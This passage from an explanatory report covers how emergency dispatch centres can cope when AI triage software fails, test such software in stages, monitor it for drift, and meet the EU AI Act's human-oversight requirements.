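| Give advice on request | Less influence from misleading advice | Little time, but staff may not know when to ask |
| Require a first answer | Less over-reliance under time pressure | 14 seconds per puzzle; possibly none if staff already record a decision |

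### Working without the software

None of these changes helps when the system is down. Staff then need a fallback that can last much longer than a single shift.

In August 2022 criminals attacked the British company Advanced with ransomware, which locks a victim's systems so that the attackers can demand payment. Many NHS 111 services, which take calls about urgent but not life-threatening medical problems, use the company's Adastra software to record calls and refer patients. Staff had to switch to pen and paper, some for weeks.

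In March 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, fined the company £3.07 million for security failings that exposed personal data. The fine does not measure the effects of working manually, which would include extra staff, slower calls, any harm to patients who waited longer, and the time to enter the paper records afterwards. If a centre took 500 calls on paper and each took two minutes to enter, staff would need almost 17 hours to enter them all.

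Staff who fall back on paper need to know which incidents are open and where the ambulances are, as well as having blank forms. A centre that takes 100 calls an hour and prints its open incidents every 15 minutes could lose track of up to 25 recent calls. Printing every five minutes would reduce that to about eight. Somebody would also have to ask every crew for its position, so the centre should decide in advance who does this and on which radio channel.

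Paper usually takes longer, so a centre also needs more people. Suppose 10 call-takers handle 100 calls an hour, and the time per call rises from four minutes to six. Together they now have 10 hours of work arriving every hour, and the queue grows without limit. Under the same assumptions as in the earlier queue calculations, this is how much extra staff would help:

| Call-takers using paper | Average wait |
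|---|---|
| 10 | Keeps growing |
| 11 | About 4 minutes |
| 12 | 81 seconds |
| 13 | 34 seconds |
| 14 | 16 seconds |

The centre needs about four extra people to bring the wait close to the 13 seconds that is normal when the software works. Calling in off-duty staff could take an hour or more. Until they arrive, the centre would have to shorten the questions for less urgent callers or send some calls elsewhere.

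Drills should include tasks that staff do not normally perform. In perturbation training, trainers deliberately disrupt a team's usual way of coordinating. Johnson and colleagues cite earlier research in which this training prepared all-human teams for unfamiliar conditions similar to those the drone crews faced when information was missing. A dispatch centre could do the same during an exercise by cutting one radio channel or removing the person who normally relays messages.

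Staff also need to practise making decisions without advice, as the Swedish dispatchers did throughout their trial. A service that always shows the score could hide it for some low-priority choices each month. This would give staff some practice and let the service keep measuring how well they choose alone. The service should be more cautious about hiding advice on possible cardiac arrests once it has good evidence that the advice helps.

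### Testing in stages before live use

A service can find many problems before the software influences a call. A careful introduction would include these steps:

1. **Silent running.** The software processes live calls, but staff do not see its output. The service counts the cases that it would have got right and staff got wrong, because overall accuracy says little about how much it would add.
2. **Local accuracy.** The service checks the results separately by language, age, sex and type of complaint.
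3. **Planned failures.** In an exercise, trainers switch the software off or make it give wrong advice. They record how long staff take to notice and recover.
4. **A stop rule.** The service decides in advance which results would make it switch the software off, and who has the authority to do so.
5. **Monitoring for drift.** The service keeps checking accuracy as callers, staff habits and illnesses change.

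Local accuracy can take a long time to measure. The Copenhagen model processed calls about 1,110 cardiac arrests during the 16-month trial. If callers who spoke a particular language reported 2% of them, that group would include only about 22 arrests. Detecting 17 of 20 such arrests would give a sensitivity of 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 95%. Centres would have to combine their data to learn whether the software worked equally well for smaller groups.

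A stop rule also has to allow for chance. Suppose a centre has 20 cardiac arrests a month and expects the software to detect 85% of them, which means three misses in an average month. The centre switches the software off if it misses seven in one month. If the software is working as expected, it would reach that limit by chance in about 2% of months, or at least once in about 23% of years. If sensitivity fell to 60%, the rule would trigger a shutdown in about 75% of months. A lower limit would catch the problem sooner but cause more unnecessary shutdowns.

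Monthly counts are too slow to catch a complete failure, so the software should alert staff immediately when it stops processing calls. The Copenhagen system apparently did not do this.

Spangler and colleagues describe the most thorough monitoring of any of these deployments. Throughout the trial, a committee compared patients' risk scores with their later NEWS values, regardless of whether staff had seen the scores. Early on, the committee found signs that the model might be getting worse, and the researchers retrained the model with newer data in December 2021. They updated it again in June 2024, when the second centre joined.

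Checking the scores' correlation with NEWS suits a tool that ranks patients, but it would miss some problems with an alert. If all the scores rose by the same amount, the correlation and the ranking would not change, but an alert with a fixed threshold would go off more often.

The researchers also planned to compare the tool's performance by age, sex and main complaint, but not by language. The trial included only adults with a valid Swedish personal identification number, so it cannot show how well the tool works for most visitors or for recent arrivals who do not yet have one.

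The table shows which steps four services or research teams have described publicly.

| Step | Copenhagen | Central Sweden | San Diego County | Seattle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Hid half the warnings at random | Hid about half the scores at random | Tested recorded calls, then short supervised periods | Used the software only on completed calls at first |
| Accuracy by caller group | Some analysis of errors, including language barriers | Planned by age, sex and complaint | None reported | None reported |
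| Planned failures | None reported | None reported | Staff tried to confuse the agent; no outage drill reported | None reported |
| Stop rule | None reported | Safety committee, but no numerical limit reported | Staff could intervene during early tests | None reported |
| Monitoring for drift | None reported | Yes, with two model updates | None reported | None reported |

None of them has described a drill in which the software fails during normal work. This is a serious omission, because the Copenhagen servers did go down, and a drill would have been an easy way to find out whether dispatchers would notice.

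### What the law requires

European law will make some of these precautions compulsory. Annex III, point 5(d) of the EU AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are used to evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch responders, set priorities or triage emergency patients. The Copenhagen alert and the Swedish risk score both seem to fit this. A traditional question protocol probably does not, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

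These obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment took effect on 27 July and postponed high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The December 2027 date applies to the uses listed in Annex III, including emergency dispatch.

Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. The system must also enable them to remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated advice.

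Making staff aware that software can be wrong may achieve little by itself. Warning drone crews about their software pilot did not help them overcome its mistakes, and in Tatasciore and Loft's experiment, telling people to check more carefully did not make them more accurate. A service could meet the law's awareness requirement with a slideshow without improving its dispatchers' decisions. The right to override the software is more useful, if staff have the time and information to use it.

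Article 14 also does not explicitly cover the rejection of correct advice, which reduced the Swedish dispatchers' accuracy more than accepting wrong advice did. Training staff only to resist the software could make them reject correct advice more often.

The United States has no equivalent federal law for dispatch software, so oversight depends largely on states, cities and the agencies themselves. New Orleans and San Diego County checked their own voice agents, and Seattle had not reviewed its call-analysis software under its surveillance ordinance. Local rules can suit local needs, but they do little to protect callers if the agency buying the software also decides whether anyone should examine it.
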